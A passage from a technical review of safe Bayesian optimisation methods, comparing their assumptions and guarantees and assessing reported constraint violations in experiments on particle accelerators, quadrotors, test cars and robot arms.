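If E equals the true error limit, LoSBO can admit a setting whose true margin is zero, where about half the readings would fall below the threshold. An operator might then stop the machine over a violation that did not happen. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E to prevent this. Every newly admitted setting then has a true margin of at least one error limit, so no reading there can fall below the threshold. In the example, doubling E shortens the first step from 0.14 to 0.13 units. Doubling E also protects individual laps when the readings differ because the car really takes a different line each time, provided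 its margin stays within 0.1 metres of the average.

#### What the user still has to know

Tokmak and colleagues argue that the Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret than the norm but usually just as unknown. It cannot be determined by testing first, because those tests would already have to be safe. As with the norm, the data give only a lower bound, which is the steepest slope seen so far.

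If L is too small, the proof does not apply. Suppose the true margin can fall by 20 metres per unit, twice the assumed rate. A setting 0.14 units from the first lap could have a margin of −1.3 metres, which would put the car 3.3 metres off its line. If L is too large, the search stalls. With L = 100, the first step shrinks to 0.014 units, which is less than the spacing of a grid with 50 values.

Still, engineers can estimate L from experience or a simulator, as was done for the Opel Astra, because it measures how many metres of margin the car can lose for a given change in a parameter.

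Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so no finite error bound E is strictly valid for it. With E set to three standard deviations, there is a 6.5% chance that at least one of 50 readings is too high by more than E. The guarantee then holds with high probability instead of with certainty. The same proof works if the error bound varies with the setting or over time, as long as the user knows how it varies.

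In the simulations described earlier, 0.018% of LoSBO's runs failed to start, compared with almost a third of SafeOpt's runs with a correctly computed β. But the set-up favoured LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues took L from the true function and chose starting points at least E above the threshold. Their tests with wrong settings changed the kernel and length scale, which LoSBO does not use for safety.

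LoSBO has no guarantee of finding a good setting. SafeOpt's exploration proof relies on using the Gaussian process to determine which settings are safe, so it does not apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly on some functions, although they did not encounter any in their experiments.

The rule also certifies little space when there are many parameters. If each parameter runs from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 0.14 covers 28% of the space with one parameter, 1.1% with three and 0.004% with six. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by running an ordinary optimiser inside each certified ball, which saves computing time but does not make the balls larger.

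### A limit on the violation rate

Online conformal prediction widens or narrows a model's error bands according to how often earlier bands were wrong. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* applies this idea to SafeOpt. Its algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, uses SafeOpt's lower-bound rule but sets β from the record of violations so far.

The user chooses the number of tests T and a permitted violation rate r. The algorithm keeps a tally A, which it updates after each test:

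A ← A + η(v − a),

where v is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. Each violation raises the tally by η(1 − a) and each safe test lowers it by ηa. The constant a depends on the starting tally A₁, which must be below 1:

a = (rT − 1 − (1 − A₁)/η) / (T − 1).

The algorithm then sets β so that a Gaussian variable would lie within β standard deviations of its mean with probability A. β is 1.96 when A is 0.95, 0 when A is zero or less, and infinite when A is 1 or more, in which case only the seed settings count as safe.

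In a hypothetical run of 50 laps, r = 10%, η = 2 and A₁ = 0.95, which gives a = 0.081. The first six laps are safe, and the car leaves the track on the seventh.

| Lap | Tally before the lap | β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.96 | safe |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.25 | safe |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.62 | safe |
| 7 | −0.02 | 0 | violation |
| 8 | 1.81 | infinite | safe (seed setting) |
| 13 | 1.00 | infinite | safe (seed setting) |
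| 14 | 0.84 | 1.41 | exploration resumes |

Each safe lap before the violation makes the algorithm less cautious. By lap 7, it accepts any setting whose predicted margin is at least zero, however uncertain the prediction. SAFE-BOCP therefore uses up its allowance of violations to explore faster, rather than keeping violations as rare as possible. After the violation, the car drives six laps with seed settings before the search continues.

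The proof requires no kernel, norm bound or slope bound. When the tally is 1 or more, the algorithm uses only seed settings, so no violation can occur and the tally cannot rise. The tally therefore never reaches 1 + η(1 − a). Because the tally adds up the violations, this ceiling also limits their number. Substituting the formula for a shows that the run always has fewer than rT violations, or at most four in the example.

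This works only if the system survives its violations and the seed settings stay safe whenever the algorithm returns to them. The theorem does not limit how severe a violation can be, so the first one could destroy the car and leave no later laps to bring the average down.

#### Can the method rule out violations?

No setting of SAFE-BOCP both explores and guarantees zero violations. The theorem is stated for every permitted violation rate r above zero, but its proof fails when a is negative, because safe tests then raise the tally as well. The value of a is always negative when r is below 1/T, where T is the number of tests. With 50 laps and r = 1%, for example, the algorithm still starts exploring at β = 1.96, and a single violation makes the actual rate 2%, twice what is permitted.

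The strictest guarantee available in the example comes from r = 2.05%, which makes a = 0. The algorithm then explores with the multiplier β at a hand-set 1.96 until the first violation, after which β is infinite and the algorithm returns permanently to the seed settings. To guarantee no violations at all, β would have to be infinite from the start, so the search would never leave the seed set.

If the readings are noisy, the algorithm also counts a test as a violation when its reading is only slightly above the threshold. For 50 laps, Gaussian noise of 0.1 metres and a 90% guarantee, any measured margin below about 0.29 metres counts as a violation. The user needs an upper bound on how often large errors occur, or a sample of errors from which to estimate one. The seed settings also need true margins well above 0.29 metres. At a seed with a true margin of 0.29 metres, about half the laps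 would count as violations, and the search might never resume.

#### Results in simulation

In a synthetic experiment with noise-free readings and 20 tests per run, SAFE-BOCP was allowed a violation rate of 10%, which permitted at most one violation. With the correct kernel and a valid norm bound, SafeOpt had no violations and reached about 83% of the best possible score, compared with 84.5% for SAFE-BOCP. Allowing a violation therefore brings little benefit when SafeOpt's assumptions hold.

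In the mismatched-kernel test mentioned earlier, where the length scale was three times too long, SAFE-BOCP stayed within its limit and reached about 87.5%, while SafeOpt exceeded the 10% rate. In a longer test with a permitted rate of 30%, SafeOpt's violation rate stayed above 30% for a considerable part of the run before falling below it. A system that cannot survive a violation would have failed before then.

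The advantage was similar in two more realistic tasks:

- **Film recommendations.** Each of ten users received 100 recommendations, and any rating below 4 out of 5 counted as a violation. SafeOpt, with an assumed norm bound of 3, recommended some films below that level. SAFE-BOCP kept their share within each permitted rate.
- **A simulated chemical reactor.** The algorithms tuned temperature and acidity over 50 tests with noisy readings. SafeOpt kept its promise only when the noise was strong, because strong noise widens its confidence band. SAFE-BOCP kept its promise at every noise level.

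SafeOpt aimed for no violations, while SAFE-BOCP aimed to keep the violation rate below a limit. The results show that this limit holds when the model is wrong, but they do not make SAFE-BOCP a substitute for SafeOpt on a fragile machine, because it still allows some violations.

Avery and colleagues' method, which compares a new treatment with an unobserved standard treatment, builds on SAFE-BOCP. Suppose the permitted violation rate is 5%, and the estimated upper bound on the standard treatment's effect fails for 1% of patients. The algorithm then aims for a rate of (0.05 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 4%. If the method relies on four estimated quantities that each fail 1% of the time, only about 1% remains for exploration.

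In the same reactor simulation and on film ratings, true violations stayed below the permitted rate, while ordinary Bayesian optimisation far exceeded it. However, the 1% failure rate of the estimates is an average, so a particular run can have more than 5% violations. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk applications, including medicine.

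### An envelope of sampled functions

The 2026 method of Tokmak and colleagues, mentioned earlier, avoids the norm bound by using the lowest and highest of many random functions as its confidence band. Besides the basis functions and the distribution of their weights, the user supplies a distribution for the measurement errors. After each test, the computer produces every random function in two steps:

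1. It draws random weights and a random error for each reading so far.
2. It changes the weights as little as possible so that the resulting curve passes through every reading minus its drawn error.

With Haar wavelets, which are step-shaped, as basis functions, the band allows for jumps that no Lipschitz constant could describe.

The number of curves that must be drawn depends on how many of them form the edge of the band. In one example with 1,000 settings, the standard formula required 21,338 curves for a band that contains the true function with 90% probability, but only 41 of them touched the edge. A refined procedure counts the curves on the edge after drawing and stops once it has drawn enough curves. It finished with 674 curves, 28 of which formed the edge.

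Sampling 674 curves can be enough because, if the true function is another draw from the same distribution, it is as likely as any of them to extend beyond the range of the others. About 28 of the 675 curves would lie at the edge, so the chance that the true function is one of them is roughly 4%. The formula allows for unlucky samples, so it gives a 90% probability that the true function stays within the range, with 99.9% confidence.

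The guarantee assumes that after each test the true function follows the distribution of the adjusted curves. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that step 2 generally does not produce the distribution that Bayes' rule would give, so this assumption is needed even if the user's original distribution is right. They leave the effect of a wrong distribution to future work.

#### A guarantee for each test

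The safety theorem covers each test separately, so its guarantee for a whole run is much weaker. At the settings used in the experiments, each test is safe with at least 90% probability, which allows an average of two violations over 20 tests. If the tests were independent and each had exactly a 90% chance of being safe, only 12% of these runs would have no violations. To guarantee a whole run is safe with 99% probability, each test would need to be safe with 99.95% probability, which would require at least about 200 times as many draws.

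Tokmak and colleagues tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, the rotating-arm type they had used in earlier experiments. The search tuned two controller gains on a grid of 10,201 settings, starting from one safe setting. The constraints required the arm to stay within 90 degrees of its central position and the pole within 45 degrees of vertical. The system stayed within both limits in all 20 iterations, and the pole swayed much less with the best controller than with the initial one.

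This run was better than the guarantee requires, but a single run is little evidence of the method's reliability. The length scale may also have helped. It was 0.01, equal to the grid spacing, so the model allowed for considerable changes between neighbouring settings. If the real system was smoother than that, there was some safety margin beyond what is included in the theorem.

### Stepping in during a trial

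SafeOpt has to certify a setting as safe before the trial starts. On a robot, the software can also monitor the trial and switch to a backup controller before anything breaks, so it can test settings that it cannot certify in advance.

*GoSafe* works in three stages. It begins with ordinary SafeOpt, then starts trials from other positions and speeds to learn which states a known controller can recover from. Finally, it tests settings outside the safe set and switches to a backup controller when the system reaches the edge of the recoverable region. According to its theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial breaks a constraint at any moment.

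On a Furuta pendulum, the first stage took 20 trials and the second 100, after which the search found another safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never dropped in several complete runs. A competing method that discourages violations but allows them found a similar controller in far fewer trials (28 and 18), but with 10 and 7 failures. The experiment also fell outside the theorem because its β was set by hand.

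*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removed the resource-intensive second stage. The algorithm records every state the system passes through during safe trials. If the system always behaves the same way from a given state, a controller that was safe from that state once will be safe from it again, however the system got there. Each recorded state therefore has a backup controller.

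During a risky trial, the new controller stays in charge only while some recorded state satisfies

ℓ ≥ Lₓ · (D + Ξ),

where ℓ is the modelled worst-case margin of that state's backup controller and D is the distance from the current state to the recorded one. Lₓ limits how fast the margin can change with the state, and Ξ is the farthest the system can move between two measurements.

Suppose a safe controller keeps a robot arm at least 8 centimetres from a wall, Lₓ is 2 and the arm moves at most 1 centimetre between measurements. If we treat the state as position only, the new controller may continue within 8/2 − 1 = 3 centimetres of a recorded position. Halving the measurement rate would reduce the limit to 2 centimetres.

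#### What the backup changes

Monitoring a trial adds to SafeOpt's assumptions. The user still needs a valid norm bound, kernel, noise model and Lipschitz constant for the settings, and must also know Lₓ and Ξ and be able to measure the state quickly. The constraint has to concern the worst moment of a trial. A limit on total energy use would not qualify, because the energy used before the switch also counts. Strong random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, break the assumption that a recorded path will repeat.

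In return, the method can rely on the margin of a controller it has already tested, where the model is most certain, instead of predicting whether a risky new setting is safe. The risky trials therefore depend less on the norm bound, but the method still uses SafeOpt's rule to enlarge the safe set between those trials.

In 20 runs of 200 tests with a simulated robot arm, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's tests were safe on average, or about four unsafe tests in total. All of these occurred in the SafeOpt stage, when no backup was on standby. SafeOpt run on its own had no violations, but it never reached the second safe region, where Sukhija and colleagues suspect it would have behaved similarly. Monitoring the supposedly safe tests as well would be an obvious precaution.

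They also tuned three stiffness parameters on a real seven-jointed Franka arm that had to follow a path near a wall. The software measured the state 250 times per second and checked the backup rule 100 times per second. In three runs of 50 iterations, the arm never violated the constraint, and in at least one trial the backup steered it away from the wall. The final controller was stiffer along the path than the manufacturer's reference and followed the path more accurately.

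A version of SafeOpt without a backup also had no violations on this task, so the experiment shows an improvement in performance but not in safety. With no violations in three runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 63% of runs. Sukhija and colleagues concede that the assumptions are hard to verify in practice. They took ranges for the kernel settings and β from a simulator, then fine-tuned the remaining values in controlled experiments on the arm.

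### The methods compared

All of these methods need at least one safe starting setting. The table lists what each needs beyond that.

| Method | Premises | Kind of promise | What the user must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Kernel, norm bound and noise model are valid; the system does not change; β follows the formula | High-probability guarantee for the whole run | Kernel and length scale, norm bound, noise bound; for the original rule also the Lipschitz constant |
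| LoSBO | Slope and measurement errors stay within their bounds; the system does not change | Deterministic guarantee | Lipschitz constant, largest measurement error |
| SAFE-BOCP, exact readings | Seed settings stay safe; the system survives violations | Violation-rate guarantee, never zero violations if the method explores | Number of tests |
| SAFE-BOCP, noisy readings | As above; errors are independent, with a known limit on how often large ones occur | Violation-rate guarantee that holds with a chosen probability | Number of tests, distribution of large errors |
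| SAFE-BOCP with an unobserved comparison | As for exact readings; earlier patients resemble new ones, if necessary after reweighting | Limit on the average violation rate | Number of tests, data on the standard treatment, correct weights |
| Function-based uncertainty | The true function behaves like the sampled curves after every test | Chosen probability of safety for each test, not for the whole run | Basis functions, distribution of their weights, distribution of errors |
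| GoSafe and GoSafeOpt | SafeOpt's premises; repeatable motion; fast state measurement; a constraint on the worst moment | High-probability guarantee for the whole run, including tests outside the safe set | Everything SafeOpt needs, how fast the margin changes with the state, farthest movement between measurements |

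## Deployments on particle accelerators

Particle accelerators are a good place to test safe Bayesian optimisation on a real machine. Operators retune them often because the best settings drift, and they usually need live tests because simulators are rarely accurate enough. Bad settings let particles escape the beam and hit the surrounding equipment. Hundreds of sensors measure these losses and their effects, and an interlock stops the beam when a signal crosses its limit. The interlock does not use the optimiser's model, so it records serious violations even when that model is wrong.

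### Two experiments on a proton accelerator

Kirschner and colleagues ran the most detailed tests at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. Its High Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA) produces a beam with an average power of 1.3 megawatts. The algorithms adjusted quadrupoles (magnets that focus the beam) in an early section of the machine to reduce a weighted sum of readings from about 60 monitors, most of which measure beam loss. The constraints applied to 224 signals that can trigger the interlock, mainly loss readings and the currents and temperatures of collimators, the blocks that trim the beam.

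The safe methods were variants of LineBO, the group's line-search method. A-LineBO follows the direction of the largest predicted improvement, while C-LineBO changes one parameter at a time. The suffix "-loc" marks versions that limit each step to 10% of the parameter range. All the variants test a setting only if the model's worst-case prediction for it satisfies every constraint.

For comparison, Kirschner and colleagues ran A-LineBO without constraints and two general-purpose optimisers with no safety rule, Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES. The first experiment used five quadrupoles and a beam current of 100 microamperes, about 5% of the production current, which leaves more room below the limits. They first detuned the machine by hand so that the algorithms had something to improve. The second experiment used all 16 quadrupoles in that section at full production current and started close to the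 best known settings.

| Method | Low intensity, 5 magnets | Full intensity, 16 magnets |
|---|---|---|
| Nelder–Mead | Violations at steps 2–4, interlock at step 12 | Not tested |
| A-LineBO without constraints | Interlock at step 19 | Not tested |
| CMA-ES | Violation at step 12, no interlock | Interlock, run ended after 50 steps |
| LineBO with constraints | No violation reported | C-LineBO-loc: interlock, run ended after 110 steps. A-LineBO-loc: two complete runs, no interlock |

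The constraints used a signal's lower warning limit where one existed, so the optimiser could violate a constraint without triggering an interlock. The absence of interlocks therefore does not show that the optimiser satisfied every constraint.

In the low-intensity test, A-LineBO stopped the beam only when it ran without constraints, which supports the safety rule. But CMA-ES also finished without triggering an interlock and reached about the same final loss, so this test could be completed without a safety rule.

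A-LineBO-loc and C-LineBO-loc apply the same safety rule and differ only in where they search, so A-LineBO-loc's two clean runs at full intensity do not show that it is safer. One of the three full-intensity runs under that rule ended in an interlock, but three runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

### Why a safe variant stopped the beam

The full-intensity runs used an earlier configuration, which merged all 224 signals into one constraint and had no safety margin. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that a kink in the merged constraint or noise near a limit caused the violation. The interlock cut off the measurement, so the size of the violation is unknown and could not be used to update the model.

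Another possible cause, which they do not discuss, is the confidence multiplier. They set it to 1 in their experiments, half the value that roboticists usually choose. If the model's noise variance matches the real noise and δ is 0.01, the theorem's formula gives at least 3.03 before the norm bound is added. The theorem therefore did not cover any of these runs. Even if the system were a random draw from the model, a setting at the edge of the permitted region would have a 16% probability of violating a given constraint.

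A larger multiplier makes the search take smaller steps. When a single signal is at half its limit, a multiplier of 1 allows the next test to change one magnet by up to 7.6% of its range, while a multiplier of 2 would allow 3.9%. Keeping the multiplier at 1 but adding a margin of 10% of the limit allows 6.0%, so the margin shortens the step by less than half as much as doubling the multiplier would. These figures assume the Matérn kernel and length scale of 0.2 used at HIPA, and they ignore noise.

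Kirschner and colleagues recommend larger margins and shorter length scales after such an event. They used a more cautious configuration in their low-intensity experiment but report no full-intensity run with it. Their evidence that the remedy works therefore comes only from low intensity, where the machine had more room below its limits.

### Settings chosen with the operators

Kirschner and colleagues asked machine experts for a suitable range for each HIPA parameter instead of deriving a norm bound. They rescaled each range to run from 0 to 1 and used a length scale of 0.2 throughout. They consider this length scale appropriate if changing a parameter by less than 10% of its range has only a moderate effect and does not suddenly push a signal to a critical value. This condition is a smoothness assumption, but an experienced operator can judge whether it holds.

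For a new machine, they suggest a check after the first safe measurement. The software plots the values of each parameter that the model now classes as safe, and an expert judges whether the region is plausible. If it looks too large, the user shortens the length scale or narrows the parameter range. In a synthetic example with a length scale of 0.5, the model wrongly classed a region as safe after one measurement, and the optimiser later tested an unsafe setting there.

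This inspection could catch a badly wrong length scale before it does harm. However, each plot shows only one line through the parameter space. Adjusting two magnets together may cause losses even if adjusting either one alone does not, and 16 magnets form 120 pairs.

The software also draws these plots during the run, and Kirschner and colleagues found them extremely valuable for adjusting the settings further. They advise more cautious settings if the predictions look too smooth or the tests come close to a limit. They note that a very short length scale slows the search, which could tempt a user to lengthen it before the data justify doing so. In their own experiments, they kept the settings fixed during each run.

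A wrong prediction can also leave the search stuck at a setting that the updated model classes as unsafe, with no safe setting within the permitted step. Kirschner and colleagues recommend returning to an earlier safe setting and restarting with a shorter length scale. They warn that, even with all this advice, safety "is subject to the modeling assumptions".

### The free-electron laser

The same group tuned the institute's SwissFEL, which uses an electron beam to produce short X-ray pulses. The algorithms adjusted the beam's target positions to increase the pulse energy. The number of parameters is 10 in the paper's text but 24 in a figure caption. A single safety constraint combined readings from 16 loss monitors.

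Kirschner and colleagues observed no losses during these runs. This is weak evidence that the safety rule works, because one of the three algorithms, CMA-ES, has no such rule. The chosen parameter ranges probably contained few dangerous settings, if any. A-LineBO-loc was still useful because it reached a similar final pulse energy to the other methods, and the energy dropped less often along the way than with the version that takes large steps. Fewer drops matter when researchers are using the X-rays during tuning.

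An earlier experiment had a limit that the search could more easily break. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) describes tuning up to 40 parameters of SwissFEL. The loss monitors were unavailable for technical reasons, so the main constraint was a minimum pulse energy. The safe version kept the energy above this minimum, and the search found a better setting than the experts' previous setting after 600 steps, or about 15 minutes. A violation would have disturbed the users' experiments but would not in itself have damaged the machine, so the result is little evidence of protection from beam losses.

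### An 80% reduction in a simulated isotope separator

A frequently cited reduction in constraint violations of about 80% comes from applying safe Bayesian optimisation to a simulation of a different kind of machine, an isotope separator. In an isotope separator, a proton beam hits a target and produces radioactive atoms, which the machine ionises, sorts by mass and delivers as a beam. *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure without mentioning the baseline or that the experiment was a simulation.

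The original study, *Efficient Tuning of an Isotope Separation Online System Through Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Garces, De Boi and colleagues, 2024), used a computer model because the separator, planned for the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre, was not yet in operation. It tuned eight voltages on the electrostatic quadrupoles, which focus the beam with electric fields. The beam had to pass through without hitting any component.

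The planned instruments can show only whether the beam arrives. A pass/fail constraint jumps from safe to unsafe with no warning in between, so SafeOpt's theorem does not apply. Garces and colleagues tried to restore the missing information with a second simulation. When a test succeeds, their method gives the Gaussian process the simulated distance to the limit, and when a test fails, it records the failure.

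They compared this with two other versions of SafeOpt, which learned directly from the pass/fail results. Each method had 50 runs of 80 tests:

| Method | Median violations per run | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with simulated margins | 2 | 16% |
| SafeOpt with pass/fail results, first version | 10 | 2% |
| SafeOpt with pass/fail results, second version | 11.5 | 4% |

The 80% reduction, from 10 to 2, compares one SafeOpt variant with others, so it does not measure how much safer SafeOpt is than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Even with the best method, the beam still hit a component at least once in 84% of runs.

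These results also depend on the simulated margins coming from a model that matched the simulated machine exactly. When Garces and colleagues made the model differ substantially from the machine, the new method lost its advantage. It had a median of 10 violations, compared with 9.5 and 12 for the other two methods, and at least 21 in the worst quarter of its runs.

They also varied the confidence multiplier, with ten runs for each value:

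| Multiplier | Median violations per run | Tests needed to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 33 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 39 |
| 4 | 3 | 36 |
| 5 | 2 | 48 |
| 5.5 | 2 | 26 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 48 |

A larger multiplier reduced violations without clearly slowing the optimisation, much as in the simulations by Fiedler and colleagues. But violations levelled off at about two per run. Adding a safety margin of up to 10% did not reduce them further, perhaps because a margin gives little protection from a constraint whose value jumps. Garces and colleagues chose a multiplier of 5.5 for their main experiment. On a real separator, searching for the best multiplier this way would have caused hundreds of violations.

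The group later tuned real hardware, a mass separator at CERN, and found settings that met the required resolution (Garces, Le and colleagues, 2025, *Isotope Separator On-Line system tuning*). The constraints were performance goals, so the experiment did not test whether the method avoids dangerous settings.

### Small steps instead of a learned safe set

Recent live experiments at other accelerators rely less on the Gaussian process for safety. They limit the search to narrow ranges and small steps, and use the Gaussian process only to choose which settings to try within those limits.

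At SuperKEKB, an electron–positron collider in Japan, large parameter changes can make the beam unstable and trigger an abort. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (Kato and Mitsuka, 2025) describes tuning three parameters that control how the beam enters the storage rings. Each search ran 40 tests within a small region around the current setting, and the region's width was based on the operators' experience. The next search used a region centred on the best result. Between tests, the software moved the magnets in steps of at most 0.0015 millimetres or milliradians.

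None of Kato and Mitsuka's runs triggered a beam abort, including those on 12 days of trial operation in late 2024. This is encouraging because the collider was taking data at the time. On six of those 12 days, injection efficiency rose by more than they attribute to normal fluctuation. However, they chose the parameters they tuned partly because the risk of equipment damage was relatively low, and they did not run a wider search for comparison.

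If every setting in a region is safe, searching inside it cannot cause a violation, however wrong the Gaussian process is. Operators may be able to confirm that every setting is safe in a small region they have used before. Moving the region makes its safety less certain, because it may then include settings that nobody has tried. Kato and Mitsuka therefore also kept the moving region within a predefined safe range.

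Step limits offer less protection on their own. In *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*, Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026) tuned seven parameters of a linear accelerator at Los Alamos. They limited each change in phase to 0.05 degrees within a total range of 1 degree, so the search could cross the range in 20 steps. They had the optimiser minimise beam loss but gave it no upper limit on that loss.

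In six live runs, the final loss was about 25% below its starting level, but three of the runs first increased the loss, with single readings up to 23% above the start. All three used historical data covering a month or more, while the runs with one week of data or mainly simulated data avoided most of this increase. Leon and colleagues conclude that drift had made the older data less useful. They also state that real-world use would need more attention to safety than step limits and fixed ranges provide.

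Small steps also saved time at HIPA, where feedback systems had to settle after every change. A run without a step limit took about 1.5 times as long as one with A-LineBO-loc.

At TRIUMF, a Canadian accelerator centre, researchers have restricted what the optimiser controls. *Bayesian Optimization for Ion Beam Centroid Correction* proposes tighter bounds on how strongly the optimiser may steer the beam. *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering* (2026) describes a system that calculates the focusing settings from a physical model and uses Bayesian optimisation only for the steering corrections. If the machine trips, the system automatically inserts a metal cup that blocks the beam near its source.

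Such a shutdown protects the machine even if the optimiser's assumptions are false, but only against dangers that the sensors detect and that develop slowly enough to stop. Violations still cause delays, since an accelerator takes time to restart. The shutdown may also fail to prevent gradual damage. At SwissFEL, beam losses can slowly demagnetise the permanent magnets that produce the X-rays, so a run could shorten their life without triggering a shutdown.

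## Deployments on vehicles, robots, medical devices and networks

Accelerator interlocks independently record serious violations, but in most of the studies below, the researchers who developed or applied the method also chose the constraint, set its limit and counted the violations. A report of "no violations" therefore depends on what they decided to measure.

### Quadrotors

Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned the position controller of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. In their first experiment, the drone had to move 1 metre sideways and settle there within 5 seconds. SafeOpt adjusted two gains over 30 flights, with β = 2 and a Matérn 3/2 kernel. A setting counted as unsafe if the drone performed significantly worse than with the initial controller, and no flight was unsafe by this measure.

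The search range included gains that certainly lead to crashes, so this result is more informative than the same result would be in a harmless range. The length scale was 0.05 for gains that could vary by 0.7, or about 0.07 of that range, roughly a third of the value in the steering example. Berkenkamp and colleagues set it before the first flight and did not re-estimate it. This short length scale may have protected the drone as much as the confidence multiplier did.

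The second experiment used a different controller, again with two parameters, and scored it only by how closely the drone followed its target position. With safety still defined by performance, SafeOpt moved towards increasingly aggressive settings, which amplify measurement noise. The drone had a serious crash, and Berkenkamp and colleagues aborted the run. The tracking score kept improving until the crash and then dropped abruptly, and a Gaussian process with this kernel does not allow for such a drop.

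They then added a constraint that measured the danger more directly, a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's angular velocity. The manoeuvre needs about 0.4, so even good settings had a margin of less than 0.1. The model assumed measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so at β = 2 a setting with a measured margin of 0.1 would need about five tests before its worst-case estimate fell below the limit. The search now stopped before it broke either constraint.

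The drone also learned to fly a circle at 1 metre per second without exceeding the same limit on angular velocity or a maximum tracking error of 0.2 metres. Berkenkamp and colleagues then used data from the slow flights to choose safe settings for faster ones, and reached 1.8 metres per second.

These experiments support the cautious-behaviour view, but the drone's crash shows that a method can protect only against dangers its constraints measure. The researchers learned from it which constraint they needed.

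### The Opel test car

Menn and colleagues tuned the steering controller from the earlier examples on the real car in two runs. In the first, they tuned one parameter in 15 tests and improved the score by 70% over a conservative starting controller. They then chose a safe starting set from that run and tuned all three parameters in 13 tests, improving the score by about a further 28%. They report no constraint violations in either run. The first run explored nearly the whole safe set and found its best setting close to the boundary, so the constraints restricted the search.

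Menn and colleagues used a Matérn 5/2 kernel. As in LoSBO, safety depended on Lipschitz constants and error bounds, not on β. For the turning-rate constraint, they used a Lipschitz constant of 1.5 on the car, half the value in their simulations.

The error bound probably kept the steps small. In simulation, the researchers allowed for errors of up to 0.1 radians per second in the turning rate, which had a limit of 0.2. If they used the same bound on the car, they could certify only settings at most (0.2 − 0.1)/1.5 = 0.067 units from the one tested, even if they measured no turning after the disturbance on that lap.

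The car drove laps without stopping, and during each lap the software chose the settings for the next. It used only data from completed laps to determine which settings were safe. A copilot could inspect the plots as they appeared.

The optimiser received some wrong readings because of faults in the communication protocol. Menn and colleagues later recovered the correct values from the logs and concluded that the method was robust to these errors. But if a wrong reading overstated the margin by more than the error bound, the deterministic guarantee no longer applied. The car stayed within its limits, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain this result.

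The paper also contains a mistake that matters to anyone reimplementing the method. The printed rule measures the distance to a new setting from any setting in the safe set, but the latest reading comes from only one of them. The proof correctly uses the distance from the tested setting.

#### SafeOpt on the simulated car

Menn and colleagues also compared their method with SafeOpt-MC in simulations that tuned one, two or three parameters, with 100 runs for each number of parameters. SafeOpt-MC violated no constraints in any run. This is good evidence for the cautious-behaviour view, especially because two of them had also worked on the simulations that showed how SafeOpt can fail.

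With no violations in 100 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 3% for each task. In the simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, an average of 3.95% of runs with β = 2 broke the constraint. At that rate, the simulated car would have had less than a 2% chance of completing 100 runs without a violation. The car therefore seems to respond more gently than their average test function, at least with a length scale of 0.2. The paper does not list the value of β for SafeOpt-MC, and all runs started from the same controller, so the result is weak evidence about other cars.

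### The race car

The autonomous race car experiment in the 2019 paper had safety violations on the real car, according to the full text reprinted in Wischnewski (2023), *Robust and data-driven control for autonomous racing*. Later papers cite the experiment as an example of such violations. The 2019 abstract is consistent with this, because it claims "reliable and safe operation" only for the simulations and says that the algorithm worked successfully on the real car.

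The car was DevBot 2.0, a full-size electric racing prototype, on the Monteblanco Circuit in Spain. The only parameter was a scale factor for the accelerations that the car's software may plan, where 1 means using all the grip that the friction settings assume. Each of the 14 laps tested one value. The constraints limited three quantities:

- **Tracking error:** at most 0.7 metres from the planned line.
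- **Wheel slip:** at most 10%. Wheel slip measures how far a tyre's speed departs from the car's speed, and a high value means that a wheel is close to locking or spinning.
- **Difference in side-slip angle between the front and rear axles:** at most 0.06 radians. A large difference indicates that the front tyres are losing grip.

According to a figure caption, the algorithm drew "non-safe samples" because the prior function did not match the real car. These samples were laps that exceeded the wheel-slip limit. The caption does not include the number of such laps. One high reading, according to the caption, was due to the car starting from a standstill.

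#### A prior that presumed safety

The prior function is what the model predicts before it has any data. In the steering example, it predicts a margin of zero, so an untested setting counts as unsafe until nearby measurements show otherwise. Wischnewski and his co-authors instead used curves based on experience with manual driving. Their prior predicts a tracking error of 0.7 · exp(5.5(s − 1)) metres at scale factor s, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres.

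At β = 2, this prior puts the worst case within the limit for every scale factor up to 0.94, before the car has driven a lap. At β = 3, it does so up to 0.90. The priors for the other two constraints permit higher values. On the real car, the wheel-slip constraint stopped the search at 0.83. If the researchers used the printed settings, the model initially classed a range of scale factors above 0.83 as safe.

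The short length scale of 0.04 gave no protection here. A test had little influence on predictions more than about 0.1 away. With a prior of zero margin, this makes the search cautious, but with an optimistic prior, the model still predicts that distant settings are safe. Stenger and colleagues attribute the violations to misspecified hyperparameters, and the caption identifies the prior function, rather than the length scale, as the cause.

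They also list the study as using β = 2, but the simulation plots in the reprinted paper show bands of three standard deviations. The study used a Matérn 3/2 kernel.

#### How serious the violations were

Wischnewski and his co-authors considered the 10% limit too strict for this car, because the safety driver noticed no sign of instability and the measurements showed none. That judgement is easier to make after the car has exceeded the limit safely. The violations broke a chosen limit on a warning signal and apparently did not endanger the car, but they would still count as failures under the definition of safety that the optimiser was supposed to enforce.

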